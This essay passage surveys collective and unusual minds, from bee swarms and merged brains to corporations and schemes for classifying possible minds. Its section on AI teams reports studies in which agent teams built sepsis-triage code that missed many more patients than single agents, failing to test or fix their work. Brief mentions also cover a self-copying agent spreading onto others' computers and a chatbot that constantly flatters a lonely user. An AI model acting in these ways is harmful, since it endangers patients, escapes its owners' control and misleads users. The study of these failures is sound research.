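The colony compares the sites, although no single bee does. Most of the bees never visit a site, and most of those that do visit only one, according to *How Approaches to Animal Swarm Intelligence Can Improve the Study of Collective Intelligence in Human Teams*. A scout at the winning site may sense many other bees around her, but she doesn't know that the site is better than ten others. Foraging is similar. *A Simple Threshold Rule Is Sufficient to Explain Sophisticated Collective Decision-Making* notes that honeybees compare neither food sources nor each other's dances, and that the food sources in effect compete for foragers.

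A swarm seems to count as a mind in the broad sense that leaves consciousness aside, since the number of scouts at each site roughly represents how good that site is, and the swarm acts on this information. Seeley, Visscher and colleagues point out that some models of decisions in primate brains work in the same way, with groups of neurons that gather evidence and inhibit each other until one group reaches a threshold. This finding about intelligence does carry over from one substrate to another. But it concerns a single kind of decision, and a simple computer program can use the same process, so it is hardly evidence that the swarm feels anything or could learn to do something else.

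### Merging human minds

Linked brains would be a much clearer case of a hive mind. The two halves of a human brain communicate mainly through the corpus callosum, a bundle of 200–250 million nerve fibres. When surgeons cut it to treat severe epilepsy, each half may act on information that the other lacks. Some researchers conclude that such patients have two minds, though others dispute this. Sotala and Valpola (2012), in *Coalescing Minds*, accept the two-mind view and propose that, conversely, two people whose brains were joined by enough connections might become one mind with access to both sets of memories.

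Sotala and Valpola estimate that this would take at least millions of connections. A 2006 brain implant they cite had 96 electrodes, and Neuralink's in 2024 had just over a thousand. At that rate of growth, implants would reach a million in about half a century. Krista and Tatiana Hogan, Canadian twins born in 2006 with joined heads, are a partial example from nature. They share a bridge of brain tissue, and each can reportedly sense some of what the other sees. They have different personalities and think of themselves as two people.

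Merging might also happen through an *exocortex*, an artificial extension of the brain's outer layer. The brain would learn to use it over months or years, and two people could then connect their extensions. This depends on a theory of attention called biased competition. Each area of the cortex may have several possible interpretations of its input, and signals from neighbouring areas bias it towards one, so the areas tend to settle on the same object. An exocortex that worked the same way and had enough connections ought to settle on that object too. Some support comes from experiments in which surgeons rerouted fibres from a young animal's eyes to the part of its brain that normally handles sound, and that part learned to represent sights. A third possibility is to upload both people first, after which linking them would be a software problem.

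The number of resulting minds would depend on the method. Sotala and Valpola expect a direct link between two brains to produce a single focus of attention, because a biological brain apparently can't support more. An exocortex might allow several trains of thought at once, all drawing on the same memories. Suppose Albert and Bob merge in this way, sign a contract and then separate. Lawyers would have to decide whether Albert, Bob, both or neither had to honour it. The merged pair's behaviour would be easier to predict, at least at first, because both were human and what people know about humans would still mostly apply.

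### Could a country be conscious?

The parts of a merged mind would be physically connected, but the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel (2014) argues in *If Materialism Is True, the United States Is Probably Conscious* that gaps between the parts shouldn't matter to whether the whole is conscious. He thinks that materialists, who hold that people are conscious because of how the matter in them is organised, should take seriously the idea that the United States has experiences of its own, beyond those of its citizens.

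The argument relies on imaginary aliens. The "supersquid" has a brain spread through a thousand tentacles, which communicate by light and keep thinking together even when they detach and swim away. The "anthead" looks like a woolly mammoth and enjoys Shakespeare, but its head and hump contain ten million insects instead of neurons, and none of the insects understands Shakespeare at all. Both aliens talk and behave much as people do. Materialists who deny that the aliens are conscious have to explain why neurons packed into one skull are so special. If they accept that the aliens are conscious, and also think that rabbits are, they have little reason to deny consciousness to a scattered group that is only as clever as a rabbit.

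Schwitzgebel then argues that the United States is at least that sophisticated. Its army goes round mountains instead of crashing into them, its astronomers watch for dangerous asteroids, and its census takers count the population, which resembles perception and self-monitoring. Its people also exchange a great deal of information. A brain has about 10¹¹ neurons with about 10³ connections each, or 10¹⁴ connections. The country has about 3 × 10⁸ people, whose eyes each contain about 10⁸ light-sensitive cells. If one part in 300 of what those cells detect counts as information from other people, the total is

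3 × 10⁸ × 10⁸ × 1/300 = 10¹⁴

The comparison is weak because the one-in-300 figure is a guess, and seeing a house that somebody built is not much like receiving a pulse from a neighbouring neuron. Schwitzgebel accepts that the quantity of information isn't enough and relies more on how it is organised.

The most obvious way to resist is to adopt an *anti-nesting principle*, the idea that no conscious being can have other conscious beings as parts. The philosopher Hilary Putnam stipulated one in the 1960s without arguing for it. Strangely, it implies that if tiny conscious creatures got into your brain and each did the work of one neuron, you would stop being conscious, even though you went on talking and acting exactly as before.

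The main objection to the argument is a more careful principle from Kammerer (2015), *How a Materialist Can Deny That the United States is Probably Conscious*. Roughly, a group isn't conscious if the only reason it acts as though it were conscious is that its members consciously think about the group. American soldiers and officials act on ideas about the United States, so the country would not be conscious. The anthead's insects have no ideas about the anthead, so it could still be conscious. The principle also sensibly implies that a car with a driver isn't itself conscious, because it steers round obstacles only because a conscious person is inside.

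Schwitzgebel (2016), in *Is the United States Phenomenally Conscious?*, replies with the story of Leo, who handles video feeds from a deep-sea trench for a conscious group. On Monday Leo doesn't know the group exists. On Tuesday he finds out, but carries on as before. On Wednesday he is depressed and keeps working only because he knows the group depends on him. By Kammerer's principle, the group arguably stops seeing that part of the trench on Wednesday and sees it again on Thursday, when Leo feels better, although he handles the feeds identically all week. Kammerer could accept this result or require that the group depend on Leo's thoughts in a stricter sense. Schwitzgebel notes that the principle still allows other groups of people to be conscious, which is all the original argument was meant to establish.

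The dispute remains open, and Schwitzgebel isn't sure whether the argument gives a reason to believe that the United States is conscious or only challenges materialists to find a criterion that excludes it. Daniel Dennett made an objection in correspondence that is more useful for choosing words. He thought that calling the country conscious was more misleading than false, because readers would imagine something too much like a human mind. Schwitzgebel answers that people should be careful about what they infer. An angry country can impose an embargo, but nobody should assume that its anger feels anything like a human's. On that view, calling the United States conscious could be accurate but give people almost no information about what it will do.

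### Corporations and states

People can ask how intelligent an organisation is without deciding whether it is conscious. *Reason About Intelligence, Not AI* supports its claim that corporations and states are already superintelligences with the example of lawsuits. An individual who faces a major corporation in court almost always loses, because the corporation hires a larger and better-paid team of lawyers. This shows the power of money at least as much as the power of intelligence, since an unintelligent billionaire could hire the same lawyers.

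Companies are better examples because they routinely design and build airliners, which no individual could do. *What Kind of Thing is Artificial Intelligence?* (Slee, 2023) also describes the corporation as a superintelligence and compares it to an ant colony, which farms, builds roads and wages war although no ant is in charge. Chief executives have less control than people imagine, and the company continues as employees come and go.

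But a superintelligence has to outdo people in nearly every domain, and organisations do so only in work that people can divide up. In 1999 Garry Kasparov won an internet chess game against "the World", a team of more than 50,000 people who voted on each move. Adding more people doesn't help much when one person has to understand the whole problem. Organisations are also slow, and they can be stupider than their members, as when a committee approves a plan that most of its members privately think is foolish.

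A commenter on the LessWrong post objected that corporations consist of people, so they start out with many human values. Against this kind of view, Slee cites the economist Mancur Olson, who showed in the 1960s that a group may fail to act in its members' shared interest because each member has a reason to leave the work to others. Slee concludes that successful groups act in their "own" interests, but this goes further than Olson's argument, since a group that fails to serve its members doesn't necessarily serve anything else. Even so, the commenter's objection is only partly right. Tobacco companies employed plenty of decent people and still sold cigarettes for decades after the danger was clear. Those people could refuse orders, go on strike or talk to journalists, and some did, which limited what the companies could do. A company that replaced them with software would lose that limit,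 and people who had studied ordinary companies might not anticipate the difference.

### Teams of AI agents

Some organisations already consist largely of software. Researchers can experiment on them in a way that nobody can with a company, by giving the same task to one AI agent and to a team of agents running on the same model. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison on 12 tasks and found that teams could be more effective than a single agent but behave less ethically. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) investigated why.

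In one of their tasks, agents wrote a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The instructions set a safety goal of catching at least 95% of cases and a business goal of spending no more than $1,000 per patient on average. No program could meet both goals, because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis, and treating only 27 of them and discharging everyone else would cost an average of $1,445 per patient. The agents had to decide how far to favour safety over cost.

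In the basic team, a manager agent divided the job among eight coders, who couldn't message one another. With Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the share of sepsis cases caught by the team's programs was about 59 percentage points lower than for a single agent. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 or less for the remaining two.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of this to *diffusion of responsibility*, which psychologists have studied in bystanders who each leave it to someone else to help. Coders kept to their own modules. Teams were less likely than single agents to run the finished program on real data, to notice that it was missing patients, and to try to fix it when they noticed. These three behaviours accounted for 84% of the gap in a statistical analysis across the models.

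That figure may be too high. Most of it comes from attempts to fix the program, which are close to being the outcome itself. Also, the Claude model that recorded the behaviours from the transcripts knew how each run had turned out, although it was told to quote evidence and not to reason backwards from the outcome. The experiments with different team structures are stronger evidence. Neither having agents review each other's work nor giving them a group chat reliably helped. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write down the safety requirements and to make one coder the safety lead, responsible for the whole system and free to change any file.

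The results differed when agents built a program to recommend news articles, where the safety goal was to avoid misinformation. Mythos Preview now had the smallest gap, about 3 points, compared with 12 to 17 points for the other models. Diffusion of responsibility also explained less of the difference. All five models came from Anthropic, so teams built on other companies' models may behave differently.

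These results complicate the advice to name the particular system instead of saying "AI". "Claude Mythos Preview" is about as specific as a name can be, yet someone who asks whether it is careful with patients' lives still has to say whether they mean one agent or a team of nine. A hospital that tested a single agent would have been badly wrong about the team, and one that tested a team on news articles would have been wrong about how a team handles sepsis. Natural selection has shaped bees' signals over millions of years so that their local decisions add up to a good choice without any bee being responsible for the whole. Whoever sets up a team of agents has to arrange this deliberately.

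### Machines that copy themselves

In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann asked how a machine could build a copy of itself. The obvious answer is to give it a complete plan of itself, but a complete plan would have to include the plan, which would have to include a plan of the plan, and so on forever. Von Neumann's design avoids this with four parts:

- a constructor, A, which builds whatever machine a description specifies;
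- a copier, B, which duplicates any description without interpreting it;
- a controller, C, which operates the other two and puts their products together;
- a stored description of A, B and C, but not of itself.

If φ(X) is the description of a machine X, then the constructor and the copier do the following:

A + φ(X) → X

B + φ(X) → φ(X)

Now let X be the machine A + B + C. The controller first has the constructor read the description φ(A + B + C) and build a new constructor, copier and controller. It then has the copier duplicate that description, inserts the duplicate into the new machine and releases it. The offspring has all four parts, including the description, so it can copy itself in the same way.

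The machine therefore uses the description twice, once as instructions and once as an object to copy. If it only read the description, its offspring would have no description and couldn't reproduce. If it only copied the description, it would produce a pile of plans and no machines. Copying also gets rid of the endless series of plans, because a copier doesn't need a plan of what it copies, any more than a photocopier does. The same trick works in English. Anyone who obeys the following instruction will write out the instruction itself:

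Print the following twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Print the following twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

Living cells similarly read their genes to build proteins and copy their DNA without regard to what it encodes. Von Neumann worked out this scheme before James Watson and Francis Crick described the structure of DNA in 1953. His design also allows evolution, since the offspring inherit any change in the description.

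Von Neumann showed that the logic of self-replication works, but he didn't build a self-replicating machine. His detailed design exists in a *cellular automaton*, an endless grid of squares that change by fixed rules, where each square has 29 possible states. Arthur Burks completed and published the work in 1966, after von Neumann's death. In 1968 Edgar Codd designed a version that needs only eight states. On a grid, every part is a pattern, so the machine never runs out of materials or wears out its tools. A factory that made all its own parts from ore and sand would be far harder to build, and nobody has done it.

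In 2021 Sam Kriegman and colleagues reported a different kind of replication in *xenobots*, clusters of living frog cells less than a millimetre across. The clusters swim by beating tiny hairs on their surface. When the researchers put them in a dish with loose stem cells, the clusters pushed the cells into piles, and within days some of the piles grew into new clusters that could swim and make piles too. The process died out after a generation or two. The researchers then used a computer search to find a better shape for the parents, similar to Pac-Man, that kept the process going for longer.

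Xenobots replicate differently from von Neumann's machine, because a xenobot contains no description of itself. Its cells contain the ordinary frog genome, which normally produces a tadpole. *There's Plenty of Room Right Here* points out that skin cells with the same genes can form a xenobot when they develop in different surroundings. The parent xenobots only push the cells together, and researchers have to supply the cells. Von Neumann's machine also gets its parts from its surroundings, but it has to assemble them according to a plan.

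The meaning of "xenobot" is also unclear. A table in *Biological Robots*, by Blackiston, Kriegman and colleagues, lists what each investigator means by the word, though they presumably agree about what they observe in the dish. Kriegman treats it as another name for "reconfigurable organisms" and describes xenobots as robots made from living material. Blackiston avoids the word because it isn't technical, and Michael Levin calls a xenobot a proto-organism.

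Xenobots and von Neumann's machine can replicate without understanding anything. So can computer viruses and prions, which are misfolded proteins that spread by making normal proteins misfold. In 1988 a short program by a student, Robert Morris, copied itself from machine to machine and disrupted about a tenth of the computers then on the internet, partly because it made more copies of itself than Morris had intended. The danger is that copies can multiply exponentially. If every copy makes one more each day, a single machine becomes more than a billion in 30 days, provided nothing stops it and the materials last.

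"Self-replicating machine" is therefore a projectible category for some purposes. Someone who knows how one replicator spreads can expect others to spread quickly while supplies last, to be hard to recall, and to change if their copying errors are heritable. The fact that a machine replicates is no reason to expect it to have goals, beliefs or a point of view, so only a few of these hazards also count as minds. An AI agent that copied itself onto other people's computers would be both a hazard and a mind, and the people trying to stop it would need to know how fast it could spread and what it was trying to do.

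## Schemes for classifying all possible minds

"Artificial" and "natural" are poor headings for a collection that includes uploads, bee colonies, AI agents and self-replicating machines. Several writers have therefore tried to classify all possible minds, including ones that nobody has built or met. Their schemes include lists, scales, sets of properties and maps. The test for each scheme is whether its categories are projectible, meaning that someone who knows a mind's category can expect something of it beyond the facts used to classify it. Shelving books by colour, however accurately, fails this test because readers can't infer a book's contents from its colour.

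### Kelly's list

*A Taxonomy of Minds*, a 2007 post on Kevin Kelly's blog The Technium, lists 29 kinds of mind. They include a very fast human mind, a mind with access to its own source code, a mind that needs a protector while it develops, and "guardian angels" devoted to improving one person's mind. The last entry is a vast mind that communicates faster than light, which known physics rules out. Kelly admits that the entries are in no order, that some are examples and others are classes, and that they may contradict each other.

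An ordinary ten-year-old fits at least three of the entries, since she has general intelligence and self-awareness, needs a protector, and can imagine a greater mind than her own. This overlap is harmless in itself, but most entries don't help us predict anything about a mind beyond the property that defines them. For example, knowing that something is a "storebit", a mind based mainly on vast memory, only lets us predict that it will remember a lot.

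The entries on group minds are more useful. Kelly separates a "global mind", a large "supercritical" mind made of subcritical brains, from a "hive mind", whose members are each supercritical. The list doesn't define "supercritical", but Alan Turing used it in 1950 for a mind in which one idea sets off many more. The distinction helps to predict how a group might break up, because members that can think for themselves can also disagree or leave.

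Kelly also assumes that minds face trade-offs, so a mind that is better in some respects will be worse in others. He could have organised the whole list around this principle by pairing each strength with its likely weakness, but he didn't. As it stands, the list mainly helps people notice possibilities they have overlooked.

### Hall's grades

In *Kinds of Minds*, a chapter of a 2007 book about AI, J. Storrs Hall names six types of AI with Greek prefixes. *Hypohuman* AI is below human ability, *diahuman* AI is crossing the human range, *epihuman* AI is just above what any one person can do, and *hyperhuman* AI can do as much as the whole human race. *Parahuman* AI is designed to work closely with people, and *allohuman* AI has different senses or motives from ours. Hall says neither of the last two terms implies a level of ability, so only the first four form a scale.

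Hall defines the upper grades by the work they could do, which makes them useful for prediction. He suggests picturing an epihuman AI as the ten smartest people you know, without their egos and copied a hundred times each. He reasons that a thousand such people could earn $100 million or more but couldn't take over an established industry. He thought about a thousand top people were then working on the core problems of AI, so an epihuman AI could improve itself about as fast as the field was already improving. A hyperhuman AI, equivalent to a thousand epihuman ones working as a unit, would improve itself much faster than people could.

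The timing is less convincing. Hall argues from Moore's law, the steady growth in the power of computer chips, that ten years after AI reaches human level, the same software will run a thousand times faster at the same cost. This requires speed to double every year, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024. If speed doubled every two years, a more common version of the law, the software would run 2⁵, or 32, times faster.

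A bigger problem is that a mind can be above the human range in one respect and below it in another. Hall recognised this and avoided the phrase "human-equivalent", because computers in 2007 already played chess better than people but read and wrote much worse. He put such uneven systems in the diahuman grade. A language model that solves research problems in mathematics but gets trivial arithmetic wrong also belongs there. The grade is so wide that placing a system in it gives little idea of what the system can do.

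### Is there a scale at all?

Kelly (2017), in *The AI Cargo Cult*, rejects the idea that intelligence has a single dimension. He asks readers to rank eight animals by intelligence, including a squirrel, an octopus, a parrot and a blue whale, and says no scientific evidence supports any such ranking. A squirrel can remember where it put several thousand acorns, which no person could do, but its other abilities are modest. Kelly concludes that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept.

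That goes too far, as a little algebra shows. Suppose each mind has a score xᵢ for each of its abilities, and somebody combines these into one figure using positive weights wᵢ:

S = Σᵢ wᵢxᵢ

If one mind scores higher than another on every ability, it has the higher total whatever the weights, so a mind that was better than us at everything would be smarter than us. If each is better at something, which one has the higher total depends on the weights. People therefore can't rank a squirrel against an octopus without deciding which abilities matter more.

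Kelly doubts that such a mind could exist, because he thinks engineers can't optimise every dimension at once. This is true when resources are fixed, but more or better resources can improve every dimension together. A modern phone is faster than a desktop computer from 1985, holds more data and weighs less.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, argue more carefully against the single scale. They define general intelligence much as Legg and Hutter did, as success at many goals in many environments, but say there is no neutral way to weight those goals and environments. One model might give a system a score of 3.56, and an equally plausible one might give it a very different score. They expect AI to be "strange intelligence", which combines superhuman abilities with mistakes that few people would make. So neither a silly mistake nor a high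 score on an IQ test shows whether a system has broad ability.

IQ tests do better with people because human abilities tend to correlate. A child who is good at one kind of puzzle is usually fairly good at others, so a single score helps predict how the child will do on tasks they haven't tried. Something similar may be true within a family of AI systems, since language models trained with more computing power tend to improve at many tasks. But abilities that correlate in people may not correlate in an octopus or a chess program. A scale is useful only to the extent that abilities correlate, and nobody can check whether they would in hyperhuman AIs, because none exists.

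### Sloman's questions

The philosopher and computer scientist Aaron Sloman published "The Structure of the Space of Possible Minds" in 1984. The *space of possible minds* is the set of all minds that could exist, arranged so that similar minds lie close together. Yampolskiy (2014), in *The Universe of Minds*, reports that Sloman refused to divide the world into things with minds and things without them. He didn't think there was a smooth continuum between the two either, because he expected many sudden breaks. He wanted people to compare what different systems can do and then explain the differences by how the systems work.

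Yampolskiy lists fifteen of the properties Sloman used. They include whether a system works on one thing at a time or on many, whether it moves, and whether it can model others, draw logical inferences, and put off a goal.

Sloman's later work on consciousness shows why he preferred many questions to one. *An Alternative to Working on Machine Consciousness* (2010) describes a sleepwalker who gets dressed, opens a door and walks downstairs, and so must have seen the clothes, the door handle and the stairs. Most people would say that anyone who sees things is conscious, but also that anyone who is asleep is unconscious. Sloman takes such contradictions as a sign that there is no single thing called consciousness, and he thinks researchers should ask instead which abilities each design makes possible.

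A single item on the list, such as self-awareness, can cover several different capacities. A program that checks whether two stored numbers are equal is using information about its own state, so in a very weak sense nearly every program is self-aware. Sloman reserves the more interesting sense for a system in which one part observes the rest at work, describes what is happening in general terms, and stores the description for later. Such a system could notice that it had made no progress on a problem. We can predict this from knowing how the system works, but not from the label "self-aware".

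The list by itself supports far fewer predictions. If each property were either present or absent, there would be 2¹⁵ = 32,768 possible combinations, and the list doesn't show which of them occur. Some properties constrain others, since a mind that can put off a goal must have some way to store it. For the rest, Sloman proposes studying designs together with *niches*, the sets of requirements that designs have to meet. For example, a squirrel needs to find its food again in winter, which explains a memory that would seem bizarre if minds were simply ranked by general intelligence.

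### Goertzel's bodies

Ben Goertzel, who was trying to build a general AI called Novamente, wanted to stop people mistaking properties of human minds for properties of all minds. *The Hidden Pattern* (Goertzel, 2006) starts with the resources a mind has. A mind with limited memory and time has to decide what to forget and which options to consider. Goertzel expects it to have specialised parts for this, such as one for sight and another for sound, and some way of coordinating them. A mind with unlimited resources could do without all this. The argument is sound, but every mind that people will ever meet probably has limited resources, so the distinction doesn't help to tell those minds apart.

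Goertzel then classifies minds by their bodies:

- A *singly embodied* mind has one body, as a person does.
- A *multiply embodied* mind has several, like a program that controls a dozen robots.
- A *flexibly embodied* mind can switch from one body to another.
- A *non-embodied* mind has none. It might prove theorems all day and communicate only in mathematics.
- A *body-centred* mind has a body but consists mostly of patterns in its dealings with its surroundings.
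- A *mindplex* consists at least partly of other minds.

These classes overlap, and Goertzel thinks people are both singly embodied and somewhat body-centred. He adds that human minds depend on tools, language and other people, and are "conservatively structured", meaning they can't easily make large changes to themselves. He intended Novamente to change bodies, exchange thoughts directly with others of its kind and rewrite itself at will.

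Unlike Kelly, Goertzel explains what his classes are supposed to predict. He says a mind with a body will tend to think in physical metaphors, a social mind will hold imaginary conversations, and a mind that has to communicate in language will put much of its effort into turning thoughts into words.

Language models are an awkward case for the first prediction. They have no bodies, yet they readily write about grasping an idea or falling behind schedule, because they learned from text by people who have hands and legs. Goertzel didn't claim that only embodied minds would use such metaphors, but someone who relied on his classes would hardly have expected them from a language model. In this case, a system's training data is a better guide to its metaphors than whether it has a body. His predictions suit a mind that learns mainly from its own experience, which was the kind he hoped to build.

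### Yudkowsky's map and Havel's axes

The best-known map of possible minds is by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI. *The Design Space of Minds-in-General*, on Read the Sequences, puts all humans in a tiny dot. Around it are transhuman minds, which might be much cleverer than us but would still be people in some sense, and around those are posthuman minds, which transhumans might grow into. All other minds fill the rest of the map. The map is part of a larger space of *optimization processes*, which are things that reliably steer the world towards a narrow set of outcomes, with or without a mind. Natural selection belongs outside the map but within this larger space, because it produced eyes and wings without thinking.

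Yudkowsky argues that two AI designs might have less in common than a person and a petunia, which at least share ATP synthase, a tiny rotating machine that supplies their cells with energy. This makes "AI" like a word for everything that isn't a duck. About 2 to the power of a trillion minds could be specified in a trillion bits, and any one of them could disprove a claim about all of them or prove a claim that at least one of them does something.

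This is a good reason to distrust generalisations based only on what people would do, but not those that follow from a limit all these minds share. For example, none of them can store more than its memory can hold. The map also shows which AI designs are possible, not which ones exist, and the comparison with ducks suits all possible AI much better than it suits the AI that companies sell. Language models from rival companies mostly share one basic design, the transformer, and learn from much the same text, so a weakness in one is decent evidence of a weakness in the others.

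Yudkowsky's map does not define the distance between two minds. The Czech computer scientist Ivan Havel proposed something closer to a geometry, in a passage that Yampolskiy quotes from Havel (2013), *On the Way to Intelligence Singularity*. Each mind is a point in a space where every conceivable ability has its own axis. An axis may be numerical, ordered only from weaker to stronger, or simply yes or no. A squirrel can rank high on the axis for remembering acorns without outranking any other mind on the other axes.

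This avoids the faults of the ladder, but whether two minds are close depends on which axes somebody includes. The usual formula for distance is

d = √( Σᵢ (xᵢ − yᵢ)² )

Suppose a person scores 9 out of 10 for language, a dog scores 1 and a language model scores 9. On that axis alone, the person is 8 away from the dog and 0 away from the model. If we add axes for walking and for catching a ball, on which the person and the dog both score 8 and the model scores 0, the person is still 8 away from the dog but is now √128, or about 11.3, away from the model. Both sets of distances are correct, and which one is better for prediction depends on whether someone wants help with an essay or a partner for a game of catch. Havel's space has an axis for everything, so it gives no basis for choosing which axes to use.

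### Three cognition spaces

*Cognition spaces* (Solé, Seoane and colleagues, 2026) keeps the axes but uses only three at a time. It borrows the method from biologists who study the shapes of organisms. In 1966, for example, the palaeontologist David Raup described coiled shells with a few numbers and found that real shells fill only part of the range, which leaves the empty parts to be explained. The paper draws three such spaces for systems that sense, process and respond to information.

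| Space | Axes | Where systems gather | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognition without a nervous system | Spatial, computational and developmental complexity | Cells, slime moulds, organoids, xenobots | Many combinations that neither evolution nor engineers have tried |
| Animals, colonies and artificial agents | Agency, computational complexity, interaction between agents | Living things at many levels of agency; artificial systems at high computation and low agency | Artificial systems with high agency |
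| Pairs of a human and an AI | The AI's complexity, the human's control, the depth of their exchange | Simple tools, collaborators, closely linked pairs | Complex AI with rich conversation, until language models arrived |

Clusters on a map of minds let us predict what new systems will be like. If nearly all artificial systems so far combine a great deal of computation with little agency, the next one probably will too, unless someone deliberately builds it differently. The other schemes don't support this kind of inference because they don't record which combinations are common.

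How far to trust the clusters depends on the axes. Solé and colleagues define *agency* as a system's capacity to maintain itself through its dealings with its surroundings. Let V measure how far the system is from breaking down, and let π be its policy, the rule by which it chooses actions. Its expected viability up to a time T, and its agency A, are then

J(π) = expected value of ∫₀ᵀ V dt

A = |∂J/∂π|

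so agency is high if small changes in how the system acts make a large difference to its survival. A hungry fox has a lot of it. A chess program has almost none, because it continues to exist whether it wins or loses, and people can copy, pause or restart it.

The formula doesn't quite match the idea. Small changes to a nearly perfect policy may hardly affect survival, just as the ground is level at the top of a hill, so a very well adapted animal could score lower than a poorly adapted one. A drone that carries the only copy of its software and will crash if it steers badly would score high, although the team places artificial systems low. Comparing a system's usual policy with a random one might capture the idea better.

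Solé and colleagues also state that their spaces are not metric. They placed the systems relative to one another by judgement, whereas Raup could measure a shell. This makes it hard to tell how wide a gap is, or whether it would remain if they had chosen different examples. The axes of the third space are also unsettled, since the accompanying diagram replaces the human's control with the human's cognitive complexity. The two are different, because a perfectly capable person can lose control of a relationship with a chatbot, as the team points out.

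That third space includes an idea the other schemes lack, that the thing to classify may be a pair. The same language model can be a collaborator for one user and, for a lonely user whom it constantly flatters, part of what the team calls a "humanbot", in which the two reinforce each other's errors. Nobody could predict from the model alone which of these it would become.

### Levin's relationships

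Michael Levin, one of the team, takes this further in *The Space Of Possible Minds*. He argues that words such as "machine", "mind" and "robot" describe relationships, or ways for one system to deal with another, and have never been crisp, objective categories. A surgeon who treats a patient with a broken leg as a machine and a friend who treats the same patient as a mind can both be right, if their methods work.

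Levin's favourite evidence comes from regeneration. Frogs don't normally regrow lost legs, but a 24-hour treatment can start a year and a half of leg growth. The researchers don't direct each cell. In Levin's account, they persuade the cells to commit to a goal, and the cells work out the rest. The result is striking, but turning a car key also starts a complicated process without directing each part, and that involves no persuasion. Better evidence would be a case in which methods from psychology, such as training, changed what tissue did in a way that a purely mechanical approach failed to predict.

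This view comes close to making projectibility the definition of a mind. Calling something a mind means expecting that methods which work on minds will work on it. However, whether they work depends on the system as well as on the person using them. For example, reasoning with a thermostat fails no matter who tries it. And a court deciding whether someone may delete an upload can't answer that it depends on the relationship.

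### Infinitely many minds

Besides surveying other people's schemes, Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, tries to prove that there are infinitely many minds. He equates minds with software, so every mind is a string of zeros and ones and therefore corresponds to a whole number. If a mind M has the favourite number N, one can copy M and change the copy's favourite number to N + 1. The copy is a new mind if a single fact is enough to distinguish two minds, and repeating the step produces endlessly many more. He also suggests making new minds by adding a delay of one nanosecond to every step of a mind's thinking, then two, then three.

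Given those assumptions, the proof works for minds in the abstract, though any real computer would run out of memory for the favourite number. But the proof can't show that minds are varied, because all the minds in the series are nearly identical. An infinite series can span a small range. For example, the numbers 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on all fit between 0 and 1. Someone who had studied one mind in the series would know almost everything about the rest, so the series would make an exceptionally projectible category.

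A list of all possible minds also can't show which ones anyone is likely to build. The minds in an infinite list can't all be equally probable. If each had the same probability p, the probabilities would add up to infinity when p is above zero and to zero when p is zero, but they have to add up to 1. The first mind could have a probability of 1/2, the second 1/4, the third 1/8 and so on, in which case a single mind would account for half of the total. The real probabilities depend on how minds come about, whether by evolution, by training or by copying a brain. Companies, for example, train models that customers will pay for rather than picking programs at random.

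Yampolskiy proposes a new field, *intellectology*, to study all these minds, with AI as one of its branches. To be more than a catalogue, the field would need findings that hold across very different minds. He suggests that a promising approach is to classify minds by the problems they can solve efficiently. Computer scientists call a problem *NP* if its solutions are quick to check, even if they are hard to find, as in many kinds of timetabling. The hardest NP problems are called NP-complete, and any NP problem can be quickly translated into any of them. A mind that could solve one NP-complete problem efficiently could therefore solve every NP problem efficiently, whatever it is made of. This does not show that any mind could do so, and few other abilities are so closely linked. Skill at chess, for example, does not guarantee skill at cooking.

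### Four systems in every scheme

The schemes are easier to compare when applied to the same four cases: the faithful copy of Ana, the retired teacher; a honeybee colony; an AI agent that runs on a language model; and an imaginary factory that mines ore and builds copies of itself by following a fixed program.

| | List (Kelly) | Scale (Hall) | Properties (Sloman, Goertzel) | Maps (Yudkowsky, Solé and colleagues) | Do they agree? |
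|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of Ana | Several entries, including a mind capable of immortality | Human range; epihuman at a thousand times the speed | Self-aware, plans ahead, can change bodies | Human by design but not alive; low agency | No: human in some respects, a machine in others |
| Honeybee colony | "Global mind", at a stretch | Hypohuman, if animals count | Works in parallel, has many bodies, draws no logical inferences | Living; intermediate agency | Broadly |
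| Language model agent | No clear entry | Diahuman | Handles logic and language, has no fixed body; self-awareness disputed | A mind but not alive; low agency | Broadly, but none covers its aims |
| Self-replicating factory | No entry | Hypohuman, or no grade | Acts on its surroundings, follows stored instructions | An optimization process but not a mind; high agency | No: the list omits it and the maps differ |

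The copy of Ana is the hardest to classify. In a 2008 version of Yudkowsky's map, the circle of humans lies inside a circle of all biological life. Yudkowsky draws the human circle so small because humans share a brain design. The copy shares that design too, which would put it inside the human circle, but it isn't alive, which would put it outside the larger one. It can't be in both places. Goertzel's classes have a similar problem. He calls human brains conservatively structured and says digital programs could modify themselves radically. The copy could overwrite any of its connections in a moment, but it would have little idea how the change would affect it.

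Under Solé and colleagues' definition, the copy would have about as little agency as a chess program, because people could pause it and restore it from a backup whatever it did. It would still object to being deleted, as Ana would, and anyone who inferred otherwise from its low agency would be making a serious mistake. A person who knew Ana could predict what it would say.

The schemes agree most on where to place the bees, but those placements summarise what biologists had already learned by watching swarms. No scheme would have led anyone to expect the stop signal or the quorum of about 15 scouts.

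Language model agents are hard to classify partly because "agency" has more than one meaning. Engineers call such a system an agent because it carries out long tasks by itself, but it has little agency on Solé and colleagues' axis because its survival doesn't depend on what it does. Low agency in this sense doesn't mean passivity, as the agents that got into Hugging Face showed. Neither an agent's grade nor its position on a map indicates what it will try to do, so people have to look at its training and instructions to find out.

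The factory would be the rare artificial system with high agency, since it would have to find ore and repair itself to keep going. It would fall in the gap that Solé and colleagues found, though it would not be clever at all. Hall thought that as long as AI remained hypohuman, the only worry was foolish people putting it in charge of things that neither they nor it understood. Building the factory might be that kind of foolishness, but its low grade would not indicate how far the consequences could spread. Patrick Roberts's scheme, from a 2009 book that Yampolskiy surveys, is one of the few that cover reproduction. Its ten questions include whether a mind can preserve or reproduce itself, but a yes would not distinguish a factory that doubles every day from one that doubles every decade.

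## Narrower terms for powerful AI, and what they do to forecasts

Governments and companies want to know when powerful AI will arrive. "When will we have AI?" is a poor way to ask, since spam filters count as AI and have existed for decades. Forecasters therefore use narrower terms, most commonly artificial general intelligence (AGI), high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), transformative AI and superintelligence.

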